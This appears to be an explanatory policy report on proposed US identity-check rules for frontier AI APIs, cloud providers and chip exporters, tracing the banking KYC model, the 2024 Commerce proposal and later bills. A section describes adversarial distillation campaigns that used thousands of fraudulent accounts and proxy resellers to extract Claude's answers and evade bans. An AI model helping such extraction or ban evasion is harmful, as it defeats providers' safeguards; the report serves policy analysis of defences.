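# Proposals to require identity checks on customers of frontier AI model APIs

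## What would a law requiring identity checks on frontier model APIs do?

A law requiring identity checks on frontier model APIs would make companies that sell access to these models verify who their customers are. In its fullest form, it would also make them keep records on those customers and notify the government when a customer's activity looks dangerous. US lawmakers, policy institutes and AI companies have proposed all or part of this idea since 2023. It comes from banking, where it is called "know your customer" (KYC). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest members of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families. Bills need a more precise definition, and usually base it on the computing power or money used in training, or on the size of the developer.

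### How a customer gets in today

The companies that build frontier AI models mostly keep them on their own servers. Members of the public send requests to the models through a chat window. Businesses and programmers use an application programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers without a person typing anything. APIs are the standard way for business users to reach commercial AI models, according to Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. (Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.) Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can watch for abuse and cut a customer off. It has no such control over a model whose files it has published for anyone to download, so a law about APIs would not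 cover those models.

Opening an API account usually takes a few minutes. The customer gives an email address, accepts the terms of service, adds a payment card and receives a secret key, a string of characters that the customer's software attaches to each request so that the provider knows which account to bill. The provider learns that the email address and card work, but not necessarily who the customer is. Some customers never deal with the developer because they buy access through a large cloud platform or a reseller, which passes their requests along.

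### Three duties and one customer

Suppose a six-person company in Lisbon sells bookkeeping software to cafés and wants to use a frontier model to read photographs of receipts. Today, one of the founders can sign up for API access during a lunch break.

Under a duty to verify, the provider would ask for the company's legal name, address and registration number and check them against the Portuguese business register. It might also ask who ultimately owns the company (the "beneficial owner" in bank regulation) and request the founder's passport. Congress could limit these checks to foreign customers, but a provider would still have to ask every customer for some information to determine which ones are foreign.

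Under a duty to keep records, the provider would store the details the founder gave it, how it checked them and what it found, for a fixed number of years after the company stopped being a customer. The wording of the law would determine whether the file held only identifying details, such as a registration number, or also the receipts the company sent and every instruction that went with them.

The duty to report would matter later, if at all. Suppose a bookkeeping firm that uses the API signs up a supermarket chain, and its traffic rises fortyfold in a week, to tens of thousands of near-identical requests a day, all on one narrow task. The provider must then decide whether the change meets the legal trigger for a suspicious-use report, a notice to the government that a customer's activity gives cause for concern. The identity record helps the firm here, because knowing that the customer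 is a bookkeeping firm gives the provider an innocent explanation that an email address alone would not.

### The banking original

American banks have had all three duties for more than twenty years. The duties build on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the main US statute against money laundering. Congress added the identity requirement in section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The joint regulation that implements section 326 requires each bank to run a customer identification program, according to FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*. FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act.

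The current federal rule, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR), requires a bank to obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. US customers must give a taxpayer number, but foreigners can give a passport number instead. The bank must verify these details within a reasonable time, using documents (a driving licence, articles of incorporation) or other means, such as a credit bureau query. It needs only a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", which is well short of certainty, and it may adjust its checks to the risk. It must compare customers with government lists of terrorists. It must also decide in advance when it will refuse an account, on what terms a customer may use one while checks continue, and when it will close one because the checks failed.

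The same regulation requires a bank to keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. The bank must also keep its notes on the documents and methods it used to verify the customer's identity for five years after making them.

eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that someone is trying to disguise it, or that the customer has arranged the transaction to evade the Act's requirements. The bank must also report a transaction of that size if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or does not fit the customer, and it can find no reasonable explanation. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it has yet to identify a suspect, and must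 telephone the authorities at once about anything urgent. It may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from liability for filing. In 1996, FinCEN moved to a single form, filing point and database for these reports.

The duties depend on one another. A bank cannot tell that a payment is unusual for a customer if it does not know the customer's business. For this reason, the eCFR text on anti-money-laundering programs also requires banks to monitor accounts continuously and, depending on the risk, keep their information on beneficial owners up to date.

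Much of what banks must do would carry over easily to a model API, since a provider can collect a customer's registration number just as a bank does. The $5,000 threshold for reporting suspicious transactions would not, because a dangerous API request may cost only a few cents. Intermediaries are a harder problem. A bank may rely on another institution's identity checks only if that institution must run an anti-money-laundering program, answers to a federal regulator, and certifies its compliance every year. A reseller of model access doesn't have to meet any of those conditions. People also disagree about whether bank reports catch enough crime to justify their cost.

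### Copying a model through its answers

Much of the current pressure for action comes from adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Toner notes that academics commonly distill other people's models without much objection. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone collects the answers on a large scale, without permission, to train a competing model.

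The most cited figures in the debate come from Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). In it, the company accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the firm mentioned most often in Washington, for just over 150,000, or about 1 per cent.

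This account comes from Anthropic, which says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases other companies that had seen the same actors. It published none of the underlying logs, and Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* offers some corroboration. It recounts that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to harvest answers from OpenAI's models. It also recounts that Google's threat researchers had documented similar attempts against Gemini. Both companies have the same commercial interest as Anthropic. Toner, who has no product to protect, finds the evidence strong that Chinese firms are distilling American models.

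It is unclear how much distillation helps the developers who use it. Toner points out that nobody can steal a model outright this way, and thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that wants the government to act, concedes in *AI Distillation Attacks* that a teacher model's answers do not always improve the student model.

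Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the three firms, by its account, used commercial proxy services that resell Claude. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a bookkeeping firm could send in a morning. Most of these accounts could therefore have passed for ordinary customers. Shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other connections between DeepSeek's accounts gave them away.

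Identity checks would make it harder to open accounts in bulk, because anyone who wanted 24,000 accounts would need thousands of convincing identities. They would do much less against a proxy service that is a real company with valid documents but doesn't ask its own customers who they are. This may be why some of the people most worried about distillation have asked for other measures. IAPS and the Just Security article both prioritize trade restrictions and sanctions on the Chinese firms, and H.R. 8283, a House bill on "model extraction attacks", also targets the abusers.

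### Help with an attack

The older worry is that customers will use frontier models to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Toner cites safety documents in which developers describe models that might soon assist sophisticated cyber operations or enable amateurs to carry out bioterror attacks. Providers already monitor for misuse, with what she calls "mixed success", and she warns that many ways of clamping down will also flag legitimate customers.

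An identity requirement would make it harder for a banned customer to return under a new email address, and it would give investigators a name. It would do less to stop an attack. Distillation takes a large number of queries, which leave a pattern, but someone who wants help with a pathogen may need only a few dozen answers, and may have a genuine passport and no criminal record. Against that person, the check would mostly serve as a deterrent and provide a trail to follow afterwards.

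Anthropic argues that the two harms are linked because illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so help with weapons that the original would refuse to give could spread along with the copied abilities. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic's post includes no measurements of what the Chinese models will and won't do.

### Checks that providers already make

A law requiring identity checks would take away choices that the providers it covered now make for themselves, and penalise those that didn't comply. Some providers already check identities voluntarily. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that OpenAI would ask organisations for a government-issued ID before opening its most advanced models to them. Under OpenAI's current *API Organization Verification* rules, the company may ask for business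 records, an ID document and a selfie before a customer can use certain models or features, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups after the February campaigns, because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. But these providers decide which customers and models to check, and can stop checking at any time. A customer who fails OpenAI's check keeps the access it already had, whereas a bank must have a procedure for closing the account. No KYC statute sets how long OpenAI must keep the documents or when it must alert the government, and customers who dislike the checks can move to a competitor that has none.

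### The position in December 2026

No federal law imposes such a duty on model API providers. In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not yet passed any federal AI law. As of early December, no bill before Congress appears to impose all three duties on frontier developers.

The main bills on frontier models concern what the models do and don't address who uses them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as requiring incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and as giving the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend a model. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would make companies keep the ability to shut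 their systems down. It covers systems that took over $100 million of computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's draft bill as calling for testing, safety plans and incident reports. Developers' reports under any of these bills would concern their models and their own failures. The GUARD Act, which a U.S. Senate (2026) committee reported in May, does involve checks on users, but these are age checks for chatbots, which establish that someone is an adult rather than who they are.

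The rule in force that comes closest to a customer check covers computing power, not model APIs. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud providers identify their foreign customers. On 19 November 2026, a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect, requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS expects chip exporters to obtain and keep records of the foreign data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers data-centre customers that train or provide models for companies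 in those countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It does not require a US developer to check the Lisbon founder's identity.

Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and add audit requirements. The changes they list do not include identity checks on customers.

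## What did the proposed US cloud rule require, and what became of it?

Much of the thinking about identity checks on model APIs starts from a draft rule that the US Commerce Department published on 29 January 2024. The rule would apply to American companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means rented computing power, storage and networks on which customers run software of their choosing. These companies would have to verify their foreign customers, keep records on them, and tell the government when a foreigner used their machines to train a powerful AI model. Commerce has not made the rule final and does not appear to have withdrawn it.

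### From hackers to AI training

The rule began as a measure against hackers. Someone abroad can rent a server in the United States, use it to break into an American company's network, and then move to another rented server. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), says that hackers can change servers faster than officials can trace them through legal process, and that if they rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller may never have recorded who they were.

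President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported later that year. In section 1, he directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules that would make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. In section 2, he gave the Secretary power to restrict or cut off foreign customers linked to hacking. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president control dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The emergency in question, over foreign cyberattacks, dates from 2015, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). (ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank.)

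In September 2021, under the Biden administration, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) asked the public how to put the order into effect and received 21 comments. Commenters said that cloud providers did not collect a standard set of customer data but normally asked for an email address and a payment method, which is roughly what a model API asks for today. Most supported some form of verification. Some predicted that it would fail because skilled hackers know how to get past identity checks, and others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds if they thought the US government might cut them off.

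The next step came two years later, when an initiative under Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy committed Commerce to publishing a proposal, according to the Cyber Policy Portal database. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, which added two requirements to the unfinished cloud rule. Providers would have to report foreigners who trained large AI models on their machines and make their foreign resellers check customers too. The January 2024 proposal combined both orders in one text, so some of its duties depended on Trump's order and others on Biden's.

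### Which companies and services it covers

The rule would apply to any "United States person" that offers an IaaS product. This includes companies organised under American law, their foreign branches, and American resellers of another company's cloud. Commerce excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers, agreeing with several commenters who had argued in 2021 that covering them would go beyond Trump's order.

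An IaaS product gives the customer "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" on which the customer can run "software that is not predefined". The definition includes free trials, managed services, in which the provider looks after part of the system, and whole physical machines rented to a single customer. A plain model API seems to fall outside this definition, because the customer sends requests to software that the provider has chosen.

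Commerce then made the boundary less clear by writing, in its explanation of the definition, that the term would also cover content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their readers), proxy services and the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Customers of those services don't usually install their own software. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained in its comments that the term could mean almost any online service that lets users input information. That overstates the definition, since the requirement about software that is not predefined has to exclude something. But the trade group was right that Commerce's examples fit the definition badly, and a company that sold proxy services could not have told from the text alone that the rule covered it.

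### What a provider would have to learn about a customer

Suppose the Lisbon bookkeeping company wants to rent a server from an American cloud provider. Under the rule, each provider must write and follow a customer identification program, as a bank does. Before opening the account, the provider would have to obtain:

- the company's name, including any other name it trades under
- its main place of business, the country under whose law it is organised, and the places from which it will use the server
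- the names of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it or "exercises substantial control" over it
- how it pays, for example a card number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number.

The provider would also need the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the company used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access. The identification rule for banks has no similar requirement. Unlike the banking regulators, Commerce decided against requiring an identification number, because it had concluded from public comments that checking national identification numbers was unnecessary for establishing who someone was and would be too burdensome.

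The provider would then have to verify the identity of the company and its beneficial owners. Commerce borrowed the "reasonable belief" standard from the rules for banks and, like those rules, would let providers choose their methods and adjust checks to the risk. The draft does not list acceptable documents. A provider's written program would have to describe what happens when the checks fail, including when it will refuse or close an account and how a legitimate customer can correct a mistake.

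The draft is inconsistent about when verification must be finished. One paragraph would require the provider to verify a customer before opening the account. Another would have the provider set terms for using the account while verification continues, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Commerce invited comments on whether to allow this early access. The answer would matter to small customers. Under the stricter reading, the Lisbon founder could not sign up during a lunch break unless the provider could check her and her co-owners in that time.

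Providers would have to verify only foreign customers. They would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to check any customer's claim to be a US person. Commerce wrote in its explanation of the rule that providers would collect the basic data from all prospective customers, although the regulatory text sets that minimum only for foreign ones. If the customer and all its beneficial owners turned out to be US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account.

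That exemption is broad, because the rule's definition of a US person includes "any person located in the United States". A foreign engineer who opens an account while in Ohio therefore counts as a US person. An American shell company would not qualify so easily if a foreigner abroad owned a quarter of it, but the provider would have to discover that owner.

Providers would have to keep the customer information they collected, and a description of how they checked it and resolved any discrepancies, for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Commerce chose two years to give investigators time to request the records. Banks must keep such records for five years. Only employees who need the records could access them, and providers would have to protect them with safeguards such as encryption. Providers could still share information about threats with one another.

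### Resellers and annual reports

American resellers would have to run their own customer identification programs, though a company that only resells could adopt its supplier's. Commerce could not regulate foreign resellers as directly, so it placed the burden on American providers. Each provider would have to ensure that every foreign reseller had a written program meeting the same minimum standards, and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If a provider received evidence that a reseller was not running its program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent hacking, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

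This is stricter than anything a model developer must now require of businesses that resell its API. The proxy networks that Anthropic blamed for distillation worked because they did not care who their customers were. The cloud rule would force an American supplier to drop such a reseller once it had the evidence. But the rule would not give the supplier a reliable way to get that evidence, since the reseller writes the program and supplies the information about it.

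Each provider would also have to certify its program to Commerce every year. It would have to describe its verification tools, its methods for detecting hacking, its number of customers, its customer base abroad and all its foreign resellers. It would also have to list the number of foreign accounts whose owners it could not verify, the date on which it would close each one, and the steps it would take to prevent those customers from opening new accounts. A new provider would have to file the certification before accepting its first foreign customer. Commerce could inspect any program, request an audit and identify shortcomings for the provider to fix.

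Under IEEPA, a civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For wilful violations, the maximum is a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Failing to file a certification would itself be a violation, so the same maximums would apply to it as to dealings with hackers.

### A way out for providers that police abuse

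A provider could avoid most of these requirements by persuading Commerce that it already deterred abuse well enough. It would have to set up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" to identify "red flags", defined as patterns or activities that point to possible hacking. Examples include suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, and warnings from victims or the police. The provider would have to look for these signs, respond to them, train its staff and get senior management to approve the program.

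Commerce would consult the Defense Department, the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence before granting an exemption. It would also consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement and whether it had joined an industry group for sharing data on abuse. It could revoke the exemption at any time.

The exemption lets providers monitor what customers do instead of verifying who they are. Some commenters in 2021 opposed any exemption because they thought it defeated the purpose of Trump's order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) instead argued that the government should encourage good practice in detecting abuse and should revise or rescind the order, because identity checks were ineffective against large-scale abuse. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the cost, but its argument has some merit. A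 hacker with a convincing false identity can pass an identity check but may still give himself away by scanning thousands of other people's computers. However, the exemption leaves investigators with less information when monitoring fails. An exempt provider might catch more abuse and still be unable to identify the person behind an attack it missed.

### Restricting a customer or a country

The draft also sets out how the Commerce Secretary would use the "special measures" in section 2 of Trump's order. The Secretary could prohibit or set conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person who had shown a pattern of using American cloud services for hacking, or of supplying them to hackers. The Secretary could do the same for everyone located in a foreign country if a significant number of people there were using or supplying the services in this way.

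Restricting a whole country would affect many people who had done nothing wrong, so the Secretary would have to weigh the harm to American providers' competitiveness, to legitimate business in that country and to law enforcement before choosing a measure. If the measure targeted a country, the Secretary would also consider whether that country had a legal assistance treaty with the United States, since investigators can often get evidence through such a treaty instead. A measure would expire after 365 days unless Commerce published a notice extending it.

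Commerce gave conflicting accounts of when a measure would begin. According to its explanation, the decision would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the regulatory text, the measure would apply "as soon as the Secretary issues the determination", but no provider would have to act for 180 days. The timing matters to providers with thousands of customers in the affected country, and a delay could give hackers time to move their work elsewhere.

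### Reporting foreign AI training

Biden's order added a reporting duty, separate from the identity checks. A provider would have to tell Commerce when it knew that a deal with a foreign person had led, or might lead, to the training of a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks.

Under the draft, such a model must either meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" (roughly, a broad model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security) or have other technical features that concern the government. It must also be able to help with some aspect of a cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up passwords or spreading disinformation. Commerce planned to set the precise conditions later in separate rules, and suggested that they might include the amount of computing used in training. The draft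 gave no figure, so a provider reading it in 2024 could not have worked out which of its customers' projects it would have to report.

Borrowing from export-control law, Commerce defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Investigators may infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The draft does not expressly order providers to inspect what customers run, but the annual certification must describe the tools a provider uses to detect training runs of this kind. A provider without such tools would have to tell the government.

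Four examples in the draft show how far the duty extends:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model of this kind on an American provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its cloud, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. Commerce was evidently thinking of the deals in which large cloud companies buy stakes in AI start-ups.
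- An American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign customer, then learns during training that the model will meet the conditions after all. The duty to report begins at that point.
- An American company trains such a model for a foreign customer on equipment housed in someone else's building. The company doing the training must report, and the owner of the building does not.

"Training" means any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so distillation would count if it took place on a covered provider's machines and produced a model that met the conditions. Collecting another model's answers through an API would not count as training.

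The provider would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The provider would also have 15 days to answer a request from Commerce for more information or to correct a mistake it discovered in its report.

In its explanation of the rule, Commerce described the report as covering the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run, but the regulatory text requires more. The report must give the estimated number of computing operations, the expected start and end dates, and the main type of AI chip used. It must also describe how the trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are protected, and list any security breach in the previous four years that exposed weights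 or source code. A cloud provider may know which chips it has rented out, but it would have to ask the customer about past breaches.

Unlike a bank's suspicious activity report, the training report does not depend on suspicion, so a provider would have to file one for a reputable laboratory in Lisbon as well as for an intelligence service's front company. Section 7.308 of the draft, which creates the duty, does not forbid the provider to tell the customer about the report, and the provider could hardly complete the form without doing so. The duty would not stop the training, and it would also apply to providers exempt from the identity checks.

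The draft includes no red flags for AI training. Commerce asked commenters which signs, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was doing such training. It also asked whether providers should have to report red flags for hacking to the government. As drafted, providers would have no general duty to report their own suspicious customers. They could notify the police, and would have to notify the authorities about hacking they discovered through a noncompliant foreign reseller.

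### After the comment period

Comments closed on 29 April 2024 (Department of Commerce, 2024). Besides arguing over scope and exemptions, commenters questioned whether Commerce had shown that the rule was needed. ITIF argued that the administration had not presented clear evidence for choosing identity checks over other policies, or explained how they would work against hackers. The i2Coalition made a similar complaint. These criticisms were fair, at least of the proposal's background section, which describes the hackers' tactics in general terms and does not count attacks or estimate how many an identity check would have prevented.

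Commerce had expected providers to comply within a year of a final rule, but it had not issued one when Biden left office. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. This removed the legal basis for the parts of the proposed cloud rule that came from that order, because IEEPA gives its powers to the president and the Commerce Secretary can use them only as far as a president has delegated them. Trump does not appear to have revoked his own 2021 order, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's website lists among the orders behind its work on technology security.

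| Part of the 2024 proposal | Order behind it | Authority in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign customers, records, certification | 13984, section 1 | Appears to remain |
| Exemption for providers that deter abuse | 13984, section 1(c) | Appears to remain |
| Power to restrict a customer or a country | 13984, section 2 | Appears to remain |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 14110, section 4.2(d) | Explicit instruction gone |
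| Reports on foreign AI training | 14110, section 4.2(c) | Gone |

Trump's order may not cover foreign resellers. It also calls for rules on identifying foreign "sub-lessees" of cloud services, and a future Commerce Secretary could argue that this includes a reseller's customers. In 2024, however, Commerce used that wording to justify regulating American resellers and relied on Biden's order for foreign ones.

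The identity checks could therefore still become law without a vote in Congress, as long as the president renews the IEEPA emergency behind them each year. Commerce would have to respond to the 2024 comments, and would be wise to ask for new ones, because much of the proposed text refers to an order that is no longer in force.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have published a final version or a notice of withdrawal since then. Because a proposed rule is not binding, American cloud providers have no duty under it to verify customers' identities.

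### A different rule for a different problem

The rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 is separate from the 2024 proposal. Its number in the federal index of regulations is 0694-AK50, as National Law Review notes, while the 2024 proposal's is 0694-AJ35. The newer rule also relies on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The bureau changed its position by using export law for this purpose. It had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) reports that the bureau still held this view in January 2026, when the House voted 369 to 22 to give it authority over remote access. The Senate has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)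 notes that the bureau has gone ahead with the rule without the new statute, and finds it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. A court could therefore find parts of it invalid.

The two rules also cover different customers. The 2024 proposal covers every foreign customer of an American cloud provider, however small. The November rule covers only companies tied to China and certain other countries, and only above a set amount of computing power. WilmerHale considers that threshold low, at less than half of what an abandoned Biden-era rule let companies export without a licence, but it is still far more than a hacker needs to rent.

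The checking also happens further from the customer, because the chip supplier questions the foreign data centre, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data centre won't or can't give enough information, WilmerHale explains, the bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a violation. In *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects suppliers and operators to need more information about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not entitle them to. An earlier rule on chip sales to China was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its conditions similarly include "rigorous" customer checks by the final recipient to prevent unauthorised remote access.

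The November rule in some ways addresses concerns about foreign AI training better than the 2024 proposal. Under the proposal, Commerce would have received a report about a Chinese company's training run and then had to decide what to do. Now the bureau can refuse a licence before the chips reach the data centre that would serve that company. But neither the chip rules nor anything left of the 2024 proposal requires an American cloud provider to identify a customer who rents a single server in Virginia under a false name, the problem Trump's 2021 order set out to solve.

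## Which US bills would require customer checks, and whom would they bind?

None of the bills compared here appears to require frontier model developers to verify their API customers. Some would require customer checks by companies that sell or rent computing power, such as chip sellers and cloud providers. The general AI bills of 2026 would impose duties on developers, but those duties concern the models.

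The table compares the proposals on the main points of the banking rules. "Commerce" means the US Commerce Department, and a dash in place of a penalty means the proposal has no customer duty to enforce.

| Proposal | Who is bound | Trigger | Verify customers? | Keep records? | Report to government? | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney framework, April 2024 | Companies that sell or rent large amounts of AI hardware | Large purchases or heavy use | Yes, in outline | Left open | Large purchases and heavy use | Left open | Never a bill |
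| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Chip sellers and IaaS providers | Any deal with a foreign person | Must collect identity details | Yes, period left open | Customers or deals that could threaten national security | Up to $1 million a day | Lapsed January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Operators of very large computing clusters | Customer uses enough computing to train a covered model | Yes | Seven years | Records, if the state attorney general asks | Up to $50,000 for a first violation | Vetoed September 2024 |
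| ENFORCE Act, May 2024 | Exporters of AI systems | Commerce decides to control a system | No express duty | No new duty | Licence applications | Export-control penalties | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683, S. 3519) | Companies that give foreigners remote access to controlled items | Commerce finds a serious risk | No express duty | No new duty | Licence applications | Export-control penalties | Passed the House; no Senate vote |
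| Gottheimer draft, January 2026 | US IaaS providers | Any foreign customer | Yes | No | Identities of customers tied to a "specified foreign entity" | None stated | No bill number |
| Cloud Security Act (H.R. 9546) | Nobody | Provider suspects misuse | No | No | Voluntary | — | In House Judiciary Committee |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Frontier developers | Developer's size and computing used | No | No | Safety incidents | — | Discussion draft |
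| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier developers | Developer's size and computing used | No | No | Safety incidents | — | Introduced; sponsors revising it |
| Secure AI Act (S. 5061) | Providers of frontier models | Model's capabilities | No | No | Gives NSA access to models | — | Introduced |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Largest developers | Developer's size and computing used | No | No | Safety incidents | — | Private draft |

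### The Senate proposals of 2024

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, sent their colleagues a *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks*. They proposed a federal body to guard against AI that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would have to report large purchases and heavy use, and to know and vet their customers, especially foreign ones.

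The framework came closer than any later bill to requiring checks on API customers. A developer would have needed a licence to release a frontier model, and the licence would have determined how widely the developer could share it. A low-risk model might be released as a free download, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers. The senators did not specify who would vet customers or what the vetting would involve.

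They turned the framework into a bill on 19 December 2024. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Within a year, the head of that office would have issued know-your-customer standards for sellers of advanced chips and providers of IaaS "when transacting with foreign persons". At a minimum, the standards had to cover:

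- the customer's name, its IP address where there was one, where it would use the product, and who its beneficial owners were
- privacy protections for the information customers supplied
- how long to keep that information
- "identifying and reporting on potential customers or transactions that could pose national security risks".

This is the only bill in the table with some version of all three banking duties. Its version of the first is weak because it mentions collecting customers' details but not verifying them. The list was a minimum, so the office could have required verification too, but the text did not oblige it to.

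Unlike the training reports in the proposed cloud rule, the reports in this bill would have depended on a judgement about the customer. They would also have covered potential customers, so a cloud provider might have had to report a company it had turned away. The bill had no threshold like the banks' $5,000, so unless the office explained what "could pose national security risks" meant, providers would probably have reported far too much.

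The bill did impose duties on model developers, and providing access through an API would have counted as deploying a model. Before deployment, a developer would have had to test the model for weapons and cyber risks and send the results to the office, which would have had up to 90 days to review them and could then allow or prohibit the model. The bill dropped the framework's licence tiers and the idea of releasing a risky model only to vetted customers. The standard was whether the developer had done enough to stop the model from producing dangerous outputs. Restricting access to known customers would not change what the model could produce, so the office probably could not have counted it in the developer's favour.

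A company that ignored the customer standards could have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill's prison terms of up to ten years would have applied only to people who knowingly deployed a prohibited model. The senators introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote. Romney retired from the Senate at the same time.

### California's clause on computing clusters

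California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. Most of the bill set safety duties for model developers, but section 22604 covered companies that operated computing clusters. The bill defined a cluster as a set of machines, joined by very fast networks, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The US Senate bill of December 2024 used the same figure to define a large data centre, but required the owner to report only the owner's name and the site's location.

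The operator's duty would have begun when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". For new models, this meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A cluster of the minimum size, running at its full theoretical speed, would need about 12 days to perform that many operations, so a customer would have had to rent the whole cluster for that long, or a tenth of it for about four months, to trigger the duty. The Lisbon bookkeeping company would have used far too little computing to do so.

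For a customer of that size, the operator would have had to obtain proof of identity, payment details, an email address, a telephone number and the business purpose of the work, and assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model. It would have had to repeat these steps before each further use on that scale. It would also have had to log the IP addresses from which the customer used the cluster, keep its records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. A corporate customer could have given a company contact instead of a named person's details.

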